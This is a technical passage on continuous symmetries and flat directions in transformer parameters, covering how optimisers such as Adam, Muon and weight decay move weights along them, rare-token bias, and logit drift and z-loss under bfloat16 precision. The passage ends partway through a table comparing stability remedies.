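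Unlike GPT-2, BERT has an output bias in its prediction head as well as β. Deleting β from BERT-base raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39, but deleting the output bias raised it only to 0.23. Kobayashi and colleagues find it peculiar that β carries the frequency information, when the output bias is closer to the logits and has an entry for every token. But adding Wβ to the output bias and setting β to zero would leave every prediction unchanged, and deleting β would then have no effect. The result is therefore evidence of how training happened to divide a constant between the two biases.

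### Two interchangeable biases learn twice as fast

Suppose a layer adds two biases directly, y = wx + b₁ + b₂. Only their sum s affects the output, and both have the same gradient g. One step of SGD gives

s → (b₁ − ηg) + (b₂ − ηg) = s − 2ηg.

In each gradient step, the sum b₁ + b₂ moves by 2ηg, twice as far as a single bias would. The difference b₁ − b₂ keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

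When the loss is ½(s − 1)², s starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent on a single bias s multiplies the error by 0.9 at each step, leaving an error of 0.35 after ten steps. If s is instead the sum of two biases, the factor is 0.8 and the remaining error is 0.11. Because the pair takes larger steps in s, it diverges at learning rates above η = 1, compared with η = 2 for a single bias.

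When a matrix separates the biases, the factor depends on the matrix. With W_O frozen, as in bias-only fine-tuning, one step changes attention's constant W_O b_V + b_O by

−η(I + W_OW_Oᵀ)g.

The output bias supplies the first term and the value bias the second. In an output direction where W_O has singular value σ (the factor by which it stretches the matching input direction), the pair learns 1 + σ² times as fast as the output bias alone. The speed doubles where σ = 1, and the value bias adds almost nothing where σ is small.

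### Counting the flat directions of GPT-2 small

Boué gives 163,087,441 parameters for a version of GPT-2 small with separate input and output embeddings and a bias on the logits. Removing the second embedding matrix and that bias leaves the 124,439,808 parameters of the usual tied model. The count below covers the shifts described so far and assumes exact arithmetic, no dropout and no LayerNorm gain equal to zero.

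| Shift | Kind | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| A vector added to all token embeddings and subtracted from all position vectors | Pure | 768 |
| A constant added to all entries of one position vector | Pure | 1,024 |
| A constant added to one column of an attention or feedforward output matrix | Pure | 46,080 |
| A constant added to all entries of one of those layers' output biases | Pure | 24 |
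| Any change to a key bias | Pure | 9,216 |
| A multiple of 1/γ added to one row of a query, key, value or feedforward input matrix | Compensated | 64,512 |
| A value bias absorbed by the output bias | Compensated | 9,216 |
| A LayerNorm bias absorbed by the next biases | Compensated | 18,432 |
| Total | | 149,272 |

The table omits one shift from the earlier sections because including it would count it twice. Adding the same constant to every entry of every token embedding leaves the output unchanged, but the first two rows already produce this shift when combined. One adds the constant to the token embeddings and subtracts it from the position vectors, and the other adds it back to each position vector.

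The other shifts don't overlap. Only the 1/γ shifts change the matrices that read from the stream, only the column shifts change the matrices that write to it, and only the last kind changes a LayerNorm bias. Among the rest, only the absorption of value biases changes a value bias, and the remaining shifts act on separate parameters. The final LayerNorm adds no flat directions because the unembedding has no bias and shares its weights with the input embedding.

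The total is about 0.12% of the parameters. Each of the 57,112 pure translations gives a conserved sum under gradient flow, but the 92,160 compensated shifts do not. Each shift in the table leaves the network's function exactly unchanged when applied alone. Combining two compensated shifts can require a further correction, because changing W also changes the Wδ that a later bias must absorb. The equivalent models therefore form a curved surface with 149,272 dimensions.

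Boué's untied version has more redundancy. Each token's input embedding can be shifted by its own constant, the unembedding gains flat directions from the final LayerNorm, and the logit bias can absorb the final β. The same method gives 251,321 flat directions, or 0.15% of the parameters.

Shifts are a minority of GPT-2's continuous symmetries. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions from changes of basis alone, with 1,179,648 inside the attention heads and 293,761 from rotating the residual stream. The second figure assumes that the input and output embeddings can change separately, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so a general rotation would change the logits unless the final LayerNorm's gains are equal. The changes of basis inside the heads don't affect the embeddings, and they alone outnumber the shifts by about eight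 to one.

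## How optimisers and weight decay move weights along flat directions

A network's position along a flat direction depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and the weight decay, because the training data cannot determine it. Plain gradient descent does not change the position along a pure translation, and weight decay shrinks it at a rate that can be calculated before training. Adam, which is used to train most language models, changes the position even though the gradient has no component in that direction.

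### Gradient descent with weight decay

Let v be the direction of a pure translation, and let q = ⟨θ, v⟩ be the parameters' position along it. For a softmax layer, q can be the sum of one column of the weight matrix. One step of gradient descent with weight decay λ is

θ → (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

Since ⟨g, v⟩ = 0, the gradient drops out of the inner product with v, and after n steps

qₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ q₀.

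The half-life of q is therefore about log 2/(ηλ) steps. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, it is about 23,000 steps, so 5% of the initial value remains after 100,000 steps. With cosine decay from the same peak to zero, the average learning rate is half as large, and 22% remains. Marcotte and colleagues prove a general version for gradient flow, showing that if h(θ) is conserved without weight decay, then h(θ · exp(∫λ dt)) is conserved with it.

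Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, using the 100,000 training images and 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They trained for 100 epochs with batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and four values of λ. That is about 39,000 steps, for which the formula gives these results:

| Weight decay λ | Predicted column sum at the end, as a share of its initial value |
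|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 68% |
| 0.0005 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 2% |

The measured column sums of the final layer almost perfectly followed the predicted curves, which had no fitted constants, even though individual weights in the same network moved noisily.

Each translation symmetry in this network shifts a whole column of the final layer's parameters, so there is one for each input to that layer, plus one for the bias. The network's total of 18,067,464 parameters implies 1,024 such inputs, so it has 1,025 translation symmetries. Kunin and colleagues incorrectly count 201, one for each class and one for the bias.

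### Momentum and two kinds of weight decay

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients, which is multiplied by a factor β at each step before the new gradient is added. A coupled L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, so the decay term also accumulates in the running sum. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly, without changing the running sum.

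Kunin and colleagues model q under a coupled penalty as a damped oscillator whose friction decreases as β approaches one. They trained VGG-16 with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005. The column sums decayed smoothly at β = 0 and β = 0.9 but oscillated at β = 0.99, as the model predicted.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the exact recurrence. Each change in q is β times the previous change, minus ηλq:

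qₖ₊₁ − qₖ = β(qₖ − qₖ₋₁) − ηλqₖ.

Substituting qₖ = ρᵏ gives ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. The roots are real and the decay is smooth when ηλ < (1 − √β)². In the VGG-16 runs, ηλ was 0.0005. The threshold is 0.0026 at β = 0.9 and only 0.000025 at β = 0.99, so the recurrence correctly predicts which runs decay smoothly and which one oscillates. At β = 0.99, it predicts a period of about 290 steps and a first overshoot of nearly half the initial value.

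When ηλ is small, the slower root is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β). With decoupled decay, the running sum receives nothing along v, and q shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ as it would without momentum. A coupled penalty therefore acts about 1/(1 − β) times as fast. Kim confirmed this in a simulation with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95:

| Weight decay | Predicted decay rate per step | Measured rate | Half-life |
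|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 0.0020847 | 0.0020847 | 332 steps |
| Decoupled | 0.0001000 | 0.0001000 | 6,931 steps |

Kim's proofs cover linear models trained on full batches with squared loss. These restrictions are unnecessary for a pure translation, because the recurrence for q uses only ⟨g, v⟩ = 0, which holds for every batch in any network with the symmetry.

Kim studies grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy. The simulated model has 60 parameter dimensions. The training data determine eight, another 12 are flat on the training data but affect predictions on new inputs, and the remaining 40 are flat on every input. The weight components along both groups of flat directions shrank at the same rate, but only the shrinkage along the 12 changed the test loss. Weights on a pixel that is black in every training image belong with the 12, and the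 column sums of a softmax layer belong with the 40. Slow decay along flat directions can therefore improve generalisation, but not if the directions come from a translation symmetry of the network.

### Why Adam moves the mean output embedding

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients still take steps of a useful size. For one column of the output matrix W, the update is

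wᵢ → wᵢ − η dᵢmᵢ,

where mᵢ is the average gradient for token i and dᵢ is the scaling, roughly one over the root of the average squared gradient. The softmax gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the mᵢ do too. Their products with the dᵢ generally do not.

This is clearest at the first training step, when Adam has only one gradient to average, so dᵢmᵢ is the sign of that gradient's i-th entry. In the earlier three-token example, the gradient for the output biases was (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Its entries sum to zero, but Adam changes the biases by −η, +η and −η, so their mean falls by η/3. With 50,000 tokens and a single training example, one bias would rise by η and all the others would fall by η, so the mean would fall by almost η.

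Kar gives an exact formula for every later step. Because the mᵢ have mean zero, the average of dᵢmᵢ over the vocabulary equals the covariance of the two:

change in the column's mean = −η Cov(d, m).

This covariance tends to be positive for the output bias, because a token that has not appeared for a while has a small positive average gradient and a large scaling, while one that has just appeared has a negative average gradient and a small scaling. The mean bias therefore falls. The weight matrix's gradient also has the hidden state h as a factor, so the same effect pushes each entry of the mean output embedding w̄ in the direction opposite to the usual sign of the matching entry of h. Both changes tend to lower the mean logit.

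The scalings are unequal mainly because some tokens occur more often than others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured the average squared gradients of output embeddings and found them roughly proportional to token frequency (their linear fits had an average R² of 0.85). If this proportionality holds, a token 10,000 times rarer than another has an effective learning rate 100 times as high.

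### Which optimisers conserve the mean

Kar proves that several kinds of update keep w̄ fixed. The simplest add up past gradients with scalar coefficients, as gradient descent with momentum does. Clipping the whole gradient to a maximum length also keeps w̄ fixed, because the clipped gradient still sums to zero.

Shampoo and Muon also conserve the column sums of the weights, though this is less obvious because they transform gradients as matrices. Shampoo multiplies the gradient G on the left by a power of L = εI + ΣGGᵀ, where the sum runs over past steps. Each column of G sums to zero, so Gᵀ1 = 0 and L1 = ε1. Multiplying by a power of L therefore only rescales the all-ones direction, and each column of the result still sums to zero. Muon replaces the momentum matrix M with an approximately orthogonal matrix of the form Mψ(MᵀM), where ψ is a matrix function. Each column of this matrix is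 a linear combination of M's columns, so it also sums to zero.

To check the result, Kar trained a softmax layer with 12 optimisers for 300 steps in 64-bit arithmetic. The layer had 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred, and 32 inputs with nonzero means.

| Optimiser | Update | Change in mean embedding | Change in mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Gradient | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Heavy ball | Momentum | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
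| Nesterov | Momentum with look-ahead | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Shampoo | Matrix scaling | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Muon (heavy ball for the bias) | Orthogonalised momentum | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Coupled Adam | Adam with one scaling for all tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |
| Adam | Separate scaling for each weight | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| RMSProp | Adam without momentum | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| AMSGrad | Scaling from the largest past average | 0.51 | 0.11 |
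| Adafactor | Scaling from row and column averages | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Lion | Sign of a momentum average | 0.36 | 0.071 |
| Sign descent | Sign of the gradient | 1.4 | 0.26 |

The first six optimisers changed the means only by rounding error. The sizes of the other changes depend on Kar's learning rates, so they can't be used to rank the optimisers.

A model trained with Muon does not necessarily conserve w̄ because, as Kar notes, practitioners usually apply Muon to the hidden layers and train the output layer with AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay). The same proof applies to the matrices that write to the residual stream of a pre-norm LayerNorm transformer, because their gradients also have columns that sum to zero. Muon would therefore conserve the column sums of these matrices in the hidden layers, where people normally use it.

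Adam also generally changes the sums of parameters that gradient flow conserves. In GPT-2 small, 9,216 of these 57,112 sums are single key biases. Each key bias has a gradient of exactly zero, so Adam doesn't change it in exact arithmetic. The other 47,896 combine several parameters, and Adam can change them by scaling those parameters' gradients unequally.

Marcotte and colleagues looked for other kinds of conservation law under a simplified Adam that follows the sign of the full gradient. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks with weights U and V, they found none unless every layer had a single unit, in which case |U| − |V| was conserved.

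### What happened when Adam shared its scaling

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk designed Coupled Adam to stop the drift. It averages the squared-gradient estimates over the vocabulary, so all tokens share the same scaling in a given column. The name refers to this sharing, not to a coupled L2 penalty. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in the optimiser for the embeddings. In the table, word similarity is 100 times the correlation between embedding cosine similarities and human ratings, averaged over four benchmarks.

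| Parameters, training tokens | Length of mean embedding: Adam | Coupled Adam | Test loss: Adam | Coupled Adam | Word similarity: Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 2.14 | 0.11 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 5 | 57 |
| 760M, 20B | 1.21 | 0.03 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 3 | 58 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.67 | 0.05 | 2.433 | 2.448 | 53 | 66 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 2.257 | 2.273 | 55 | 66 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.87 | 0.23 | 2.278 | 2.277 | 52 | 67 |
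| 2.6B, 210B | 0.96 | 0.49 | 2.131 | 2.129 | 54 | 67 |

Coupled Adam made the mean embedding much shorter in every pair. It lowered the loss of the small models when they had enough data, but slightly raised the loss of the two large models trained on a roughly compute-optimal amount of text. With four times as much text, the large models had almost the same loss with or without Coupled Adam. Each small-model result averages three runs, but each large-model result comes from one, so the last two loss differences could easily be noise.

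These losses are weak evidence about the flat direction itself, because the paper's analysis assumes tied embeddings, which let w̄ affect predictions. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that tying may also explain why Coupled Adam did not keep the mean fixed in the largest runs. Besides stopping the drift, Coupled Adam lowers the learning rates of rare tokens relative to common ones, which would change training even if w̄ had no effect.

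One ablation used SGD with a tuned learning rate to train the embeddings of the 125M model. After 20 billion tokens the loss was 3.00, between Coupled Adam's 2.97 and Adam's 3.03. After 5 billion tokens, SGD had the highest loss of the three (3.17, against 3.12 and 3.14).

The gain in word similarity also needs careful interpretation, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes the cosines between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 0.96. A fairer test would subtract the mean from the Adam embeddings before computing the cosines, and might show a smaller gain.

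### Rare tokens can lose probability under Adam

Kar's main result is that the same scaling also changes the differences between logits, and therefore the predictions. Centring the embeddings does not remove this effect.

Suppose a token appears once every N batches of B examples, so its true frequency is 1/(NB), and the model gives it probability p. The gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is p in each batch without the token and about −1/B in the batch with it. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit in the batches without the token and raises it in the batch with it, and these changes cancel when p equals the true frequency.

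RMSProp divides each push by a root-mean-square average that jumps when the token appears and then fades. The upward push gets the largest divisor, and later downward pushes get smaller and smaller ones. Let β₂ be the factor by which the average squared gradient fades at each step, and let κ = N(1 − β₂), the gap between appearances measured in units of the average's memory. When N is large, a downward push n steps after an appearance is magnified by e^(κn/2N) relative to the upward push. Adding up the downward pushes, the balance is

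pN · (2/κ)(e^(κ/2) − 1) = 1/B,

and dividing p by the true frequency gives

p/(true frequency) = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.03 at κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both kinds of push equally. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about 1 in 80,000.

Real tokens arrive irregularly, and Kar found a larger bias with random arrivals. In a simulated model of single-token frequencies with κ near 5, RMSProp gave tokens about 3% of their true frequency, while the formula predicts 22%. Sign descent is worse because it has no balance point for a token that appears in fewer than half of the batches, so it keeps lowering that token's logit at a constant expected rate.

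Kar then trained a small language model, with untied embeddings, on text generated by a known random process. In the table, the divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from that process. The column for rare tokens, which are those expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch, gives the average log ratio of their predicted to actual frequency.

| Optimiser | Test loss | Divergence | Log ratio for rare tokens | Mean logit |
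|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 3.467 | 0.094 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 3.603 | 0.228 | −2.72 | −46.83 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 3.537 | 0.159 | −0.06 | −8.45 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 3.500 | 0.124 | −0.14 | −5.25 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 3.499 | 0.124 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| AdamW, β₂ = 0.95, λ = 0.1 | 3.558 | 0.183 | −2.25 | −16.04 |

Training with Adam at β₂ = 0.95 gave rare tokens predicted probabilities of only about 7% of their actual frequencies (geometric mean). AMSGrad and Coupled Adam nearly removed this bias, as the theory predicts. The mean logit drifted to −5.25 with AMSGrad but not with Coupled Adam, yet the two fit the data equally well, as expected if the mean logit has no effect on learning. The rare-token bias cannot explain every difference in the table, because Adam with β₂ = 0.999 shows almost none of it and still fits worse than AMSGrad.

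It is unclear how much the bias matters for large language models. Pretraining batches often contain millions of tokens, so κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens. The bias is more likely to appear in fine-tuning with small batches.

### Whether the flat component can affect predictions

The drift of w̄ would matter if it changed how the rest of the network learned. Split the output matrix into its common part and the remainder:

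W = 1w̄ᵀ + R,

where row i of R is wᵢ − w̄. AdamW's update is W → (1 − ηλ)W − ηU, where U is the scaled momentum. Let ū be the average row of U. The two parts then follow

w̄ → (1 − ηλ)w̄ − ηū,

R → (1 − ηλ)R − η(U − 1ūᵀ).

U is computed from past gradients, which don't depend on w̄ in an untied softmax layer. Therefore, w̄ has no effect on R or any other layer, although R affects w̄. If two runs use the same batches and start with output matrices that differ by 1uᵀ, they make identical predictions at every step, and the difference between the matrices shrinks to (1 − ηλ)ⁿ1uᵀ after n steps.

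The equations above show that decoupled weight decay does not make the common shift matter. Neither does a coupled L2 penalty if the optimiser is SGD, with or without momentum, because the penalty then enters the update linearly. In these cases, weight decay does not belong on Kar's list of things that can make the shift matter, which also includes rounding errors, tied embeddings and z-loss.

With a coupled penalty, Adam averages the squares of gᵢ + λwᵢ. Since wᵢ contains the common part w̄, w̄ changes each token's scaling. Suppose two tokens have weights 0.5 and −0.5 and gradients 0.01 and −0.01, with λ = 0.01. The penalised gradients are 0.015 and −0.015, so Adam's first step lowers the first weight by η and raises the second by η, and their difference falls by 2η. Suppose instead that we add 3 to both weights before this step. The predictions and loss gradients stay the same, but the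 penalised gradients become 0.045 and 0.015. Adam then lowers both weights by η and their difference does not change, so the original and shifted networks compute different functions after the step.

If λw̄ is much larger than the gradients in some column, every token's divisor in that column is about λ|w̄|, and the differences between tokens' weights change slowly there until the penalty has shrunk the common part w̄. The common part also affects these differences in optimisers such as LAMB, which scale a layer's step by the length of its weights, because that length includes w̄.

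Motion along a flat direction can also matter in an optimiser that limits the total speed of the parameters. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) studies Energy Conserving Descent, which treats the parameters as a frictionless moving body with fixed total energy. Attention heads have rotation symmetries, and energy that goes into rotating the queries and keys together is not available for reducing the loss. Adding fixed random query and value biases broke those symmetries and made the optimiser competitive with others that use much more memory on a 124M-parameter GPT-2. The paper considers only rotations, but the energy argument also applies to translations. Momentum along a pure translation is conserved too, and any energy in that motion would not help reduce the loss.

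None of this reasoning extends to compensated shifts, whose shifted copies can train apart even under plain SGD.

### Where Adam's drift and weight decay balance

With AdamW, the covariance formula and the decay combine into

w̄ → (1 − ηλ)w̄ − ηC,

where entry j of C is the covariance of scaling and momentum in column j. If C were constant, w̄ would settle where the two terms cancel, at

w̄ = −C/λ.

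The learning rate affects how quickly w̄ approaches its final value (the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps) but not the value itself. When C varies, the same formula holds with C replaced by a weighted average of its past values, in which older ones count for less. Adam's scaled updates are usually no larger than about 1, so a decay of 0.1 keeps each entry of w̄ within roughly 10 of zero. This bound is loose compared with the initial standard deviation of Kar's output weights, which was 0.02.

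Kar's language model, trained for 20,000 steps at η = 0.003, provides a rough check. With a constant C, w̄ would move by 60C without decay and by 10C with λ = 0.1, a ratio of six. The measured mean logits were −46.83 and −16.04 respectively, a ratio of about three. The calculation ignores changes in C and in the hidden states, and Kar applied decay only to matrices, so decay did not limit drift in the output bias. The balance still explains the main observation that weight decay reduced the drift without stopping it.

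### Which solution a penalty selects

A penalty in the loss removes the freedom along a flat direction by making some of the equivalent solutions cheaper than others. Under an L2 penalty (λ/2)|θ|², every minimum satisfies

0 = ⟨∇L + λθ, v⟩ = λ⟨θ, v⟩,

so the parameters have no component along v. For a softmax layer this means w̄ = 0. The result needs no convexity and holds for deep networks. AdamW is an exception, since it does not minimise an L2-penalised loss, and in general it takes w̄ to −C/λ instead of zero.

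An L1 penalty adds up absolute values. Among the equivalent versions of a column, the cheapest minimises Σᵢ|wᵢ + k| over the shift k. If more entries are positive than negative, lowering them all reduces the sum, so at the minimum the column has a median of zero. For the earlier intercept-only model with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two choices are:

| Class | Mean zero (L2) | Median zero (L1) |
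|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.511 |
| 2 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.441 | −0.405 |

The table shows only which of the equivalent solutions minimises each penalty. A penalised fit would also shrink the differences between classes. With an even number of classes, any shift that puts zero between the two middle values gives the same L1 penalty, so L1 can leave the shift partly undetermined.

Statisticians routinely use such penalties. The software package glmnet, by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, fits models with L2 penalties (ridge regression), L1 penalties (the lasso) and mixtures of the two. For a mixture, the selected shift lies between the mean and the median. A penalty makes it workable to keep a coefficient vector for every class instead of fixing a reference class, as *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* does. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic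 regression models* notes that a ridge penalty makes the objective strictly convex and the solution unique. That paper's penalty leaves out the intercept, which is harmless with two outcomes and one coefficient vector. With a vector for every class, it would leave one flat direction, along which all the intercepts shift equally.

Redundant biases show another consequence of penalties. If a layer adds b₁ + b₂ and only their sum s matters, an L2 penalty is smallest when each equals s/2. The cost is then

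(λ/2)(s²/4 + s²/4) = λs²/4,

half of what a single bias would cost. With a loss of ½(s − 1)² and λ = 0.1, a single bias settles at 0.909 and the pair's sum at 0.952. An L1 penalty gives no such discount, because |b₁| + |b₂| equals |s| for any split in which the signs agree. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes the usual pattern with correlated variables: ridge regression shrinks their coefficients towards each other, while the lasso picks one variable and ignores the rest. When two parameters are exact duplicates, L1 has no preference, and the split depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

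The value and output biases of an attention layer have a matrix between them, so the split is uneven. For a fixed output matrix W_O and a required constant W_O b_V + b_O, the cheapest choice satisfies

b_V = W_Oᵀb_O.

In an output direction where W_O has singular value σ, the output bias supplies 1/(1 + σ²) of the constant and the value bias supplies the rest. The penalty is 1/(1 + σ²) times that of an output bias alone, and the pair learns faster by a factor of 1 + σ². An L2 penalty on both biases also makes b_V − W_Oᵀb_O zero at every minimum, although gradient flow does not conserve this quantity when W_O changes.

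Many training recipes, including Kar's, exempt biases from weight decay. A redundant key bias then keeps its initial value under SGD or Adam in exact arithmetic, whereas decay would slowly have removed it. Nothing counteracts Adam's drift in the mean output bias either. When two interchangeable biases share a constant and both are exempt, the penalty no longer depends on how the constant is split between them. If only one is exempt, the penalty is lowest when that bias holds the whole constant.

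## Logit drift and finite-precision arithmetic

Adam can push the mean output embedding far from zero. In an untied model, this drift should not affect the predictions or any other weight, but it often precedes a failed training run. Google researchers encountered it in 2022 while training the language model PaLM, and Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). In one transformer with 2.4 million parameters, the logits became very negative towards the end of training.

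The proof that the drift is harmless assumes exact arithmetic. In finite-precision arithmetic, the rounding error in a logit depends on the logit's absolute size, which includes the offset that softmax ignores.

### Rounding large logits

Most large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores seven binary digits after the leading 1. Its values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are therefore 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. 32-bit floating-point numbers store 23 such digits, so their spacing is 65,536 times finer.

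| Size of the logit | Step in bfloat16 | Step in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00000012 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.0000019 |
| 128 to 256 | 1 | 0.000015 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | 0.00012 |
| 32,768 to 65,536 | 256 | 0.0039 |

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, give an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The exact probability of the first is

1 / (1 + 10 exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.142.

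Suppose the first of eleven logits is 128.5 and the other ten are 128. Bfloat16 has no value between 128 and 129, and it rounds 128.5 to 128. All eleven logits are then equal, and the first probability drops from 0.142 to 1/11, or 0.091. If the first token is the correct one, its loss rises from 1.96 to 2.40. Subtracting 128 from every logit leaves the exact probabilities unchanged and gives logits of 0.5 and 0, which bfloat16 represents without error.

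Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, because exp(128.5) is too large for either format. This prevents overflow, but it comes too late to help with rounding. By then the output layer has already produced eleven logits of 128, and subtracting 128 gives eleven zeros. Converting the rounded logits to 32 bits first makes no difference. (Subtracting the mean key in attention did help, because it came before the rounding.)

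The offset can also reduce the precision of the weights before any logits are computed. If the entries in one column of the output matrix are all close to 3, their bfloat16 versions can differ only in steps of 0.016, so any finer differences learned in training cannot be represented exactly.

*FoAViS* (2026) describes a vision model that learns where to look next. Some of its logits reached about 40,000, where bfloat16 values are 256 apart, so the largest logits could round to the same value. Computing the logits in 32 bits avoids these ties. The ties enlarged the gradients on ImageNet but did not by themselves cause the model's drop in performance.

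### Offsets in released models

*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) measured the mean logit of seven language models on Wikipedia text. For 99% of the predictions, the mean logit's absolute value was below the figure in the middle column.

| Model | Absolute mean logit, 99th percentile | Bfloat16 step at that size |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
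| GPT-2 small | 263.9 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 273.9 | 2 |
| GPT-2 large | 8.5 | 0.063 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 | 4 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 | 0.031 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 0.016 |

Subtracting the offset from the logits left every model's perplexity unchanged to two decimal places. The largest model in each family has a small offset, so the offset doesn't simply grow with model size. The last column gives the resolution available when these models run in bfloat16, whichever format they were trained in.

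### Remedies and what they do to the offset

The usual remedy is z-loss, the penalty λ(log Z)² on the softmax denominator Z, typically with λ = 10⁻⁴. The entries of its gradient with respect to the logits sum to 2λ log Z, so gradient descent can move the offset. Let z̄ be the mean logit and Z̃ the denominator computed after subtracting z̄ from every logit. Then log Z = z̄ + log Z̃, and the penalty is a parabola in z̄ with its minimum at z̄ = −log Z̃. Z-loss therefore pulls the offset towards a moderate negative value instead of zero. With 50,304 equal logits, this value is −10.8.

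Stollenwerk and colleagues object that z-loss does not control individual negative logits. For example, one logit at 0 and all the others at −1,000 give log Z ≈ 0 and almost no penalty. The penalty also affects the differences between logits, because moving w̄ changes log Z by an amount linear in the hidden state, which generally can't bring log Z to zero on every input.

Z-loss can produce large gradients when the logits already have a large offset. Kim continued training GPT-2 small with a penalty on (log Z − log V)² and λ = 10⁻³, ten times the usual value. At the start, log Z differed from log V by up to about 260, so the entries of the penalty's gradient with respect to the logits could sum to about 0.5 in absolute value. The 99th percentile of the full gradient's norm was 47.8 with this penalty, 5.7 when Kim applied it to centred logits and 5.6 without any penalty. The final perplexities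 were close, at 21.91, 21.84 and 21.90 respectively. At the usual λ, z-loss raised perplexity by only 0.03.

Logit soft-capping keeps logits between −30 and 30, where the bfloat16 step is at most 0.125, but the output layer may already have rounded them before the cap is applied. Zoph and colleagues make the same argument against clipping, which happens after the rounding error and adds another. Soft-capping probably helps indirectly. It squeezes large logits together, so a large offset raises the loss and training shrinks the offset.

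Stollenwerk and colleagues propose two remedies that act on w̄ directly. μ-centering subtracts w̄ after each training step, and μ-loss adds the penalty λ|w̄|² to the training loss. The gradient of μ-loss with respect to each row is 2λw̄/V, which is tiny for a large vocabulary. Adam enlarges small gradients, which is presumably why λ = 10⁻⁴ is enough.

Weight decay also shrinks w̄. Both Wortsman's and Stollenwerk's groups use a version that doesn't scale with the peak learning rate:

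θ → (1 − λ)θ − ηU, with λ = 10⁻⁴.

Adam's drift and this decay balance at an offset of w̄ = −(η/λ)C, where C is the covariance of scaling and momentum from the previous section. The learning rate cancels in ordinary AdamW, but here a higher rate gives a larger offset. At η = 0.3, this decay is equivalent to an AdamW weight decay coefficient of only 0.00033, so it is unlikely to keep the offset small.

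### Z-loss in recent training recipes

Z-loss first appeared in Google's Mesh TensorFlow library, and PaLM made it popular. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, Meta's Chameleon and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all use it. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 recipe of Marin, an open project whose largest run is a 535-billion-parameter model, also uses it. In Marin's ablations, removing z-loss made results substantially worse.

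Zoph and colleagues adapted z-loss to mixture-of-experts models by applying it to the router, a small softmax layer that decides which subnetworks process each token. Four of their six runs without this penalty were stable. All three runs with it were stable, and quality improved slightly. This is weak evidence that the penalty improves stability, because if two thirds of runs are stable without it, three runs in a row would all be stable about 30% of the time.

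### Comparing remedies across learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues measure stability by learning-rate sensitivity. They train the same model at several learning rates and take each final loss, or the loss at initialisation if that is lower. They subtract the best loss in the sweep from each of these and average the differences. A model that trains equally well at every rate has a sensitivity of zero.

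Stollenwerk and colleagues used this measure to compare five remedies. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens in bfloat16, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. With tied and untied versions, that makes 420 runs. These are the sensitivities of the untied models, where lower is better:

| Parameters | No remedy | Weight decay | Z-loss | Soft-capping | μ-loss | μ-centering |
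|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29M | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
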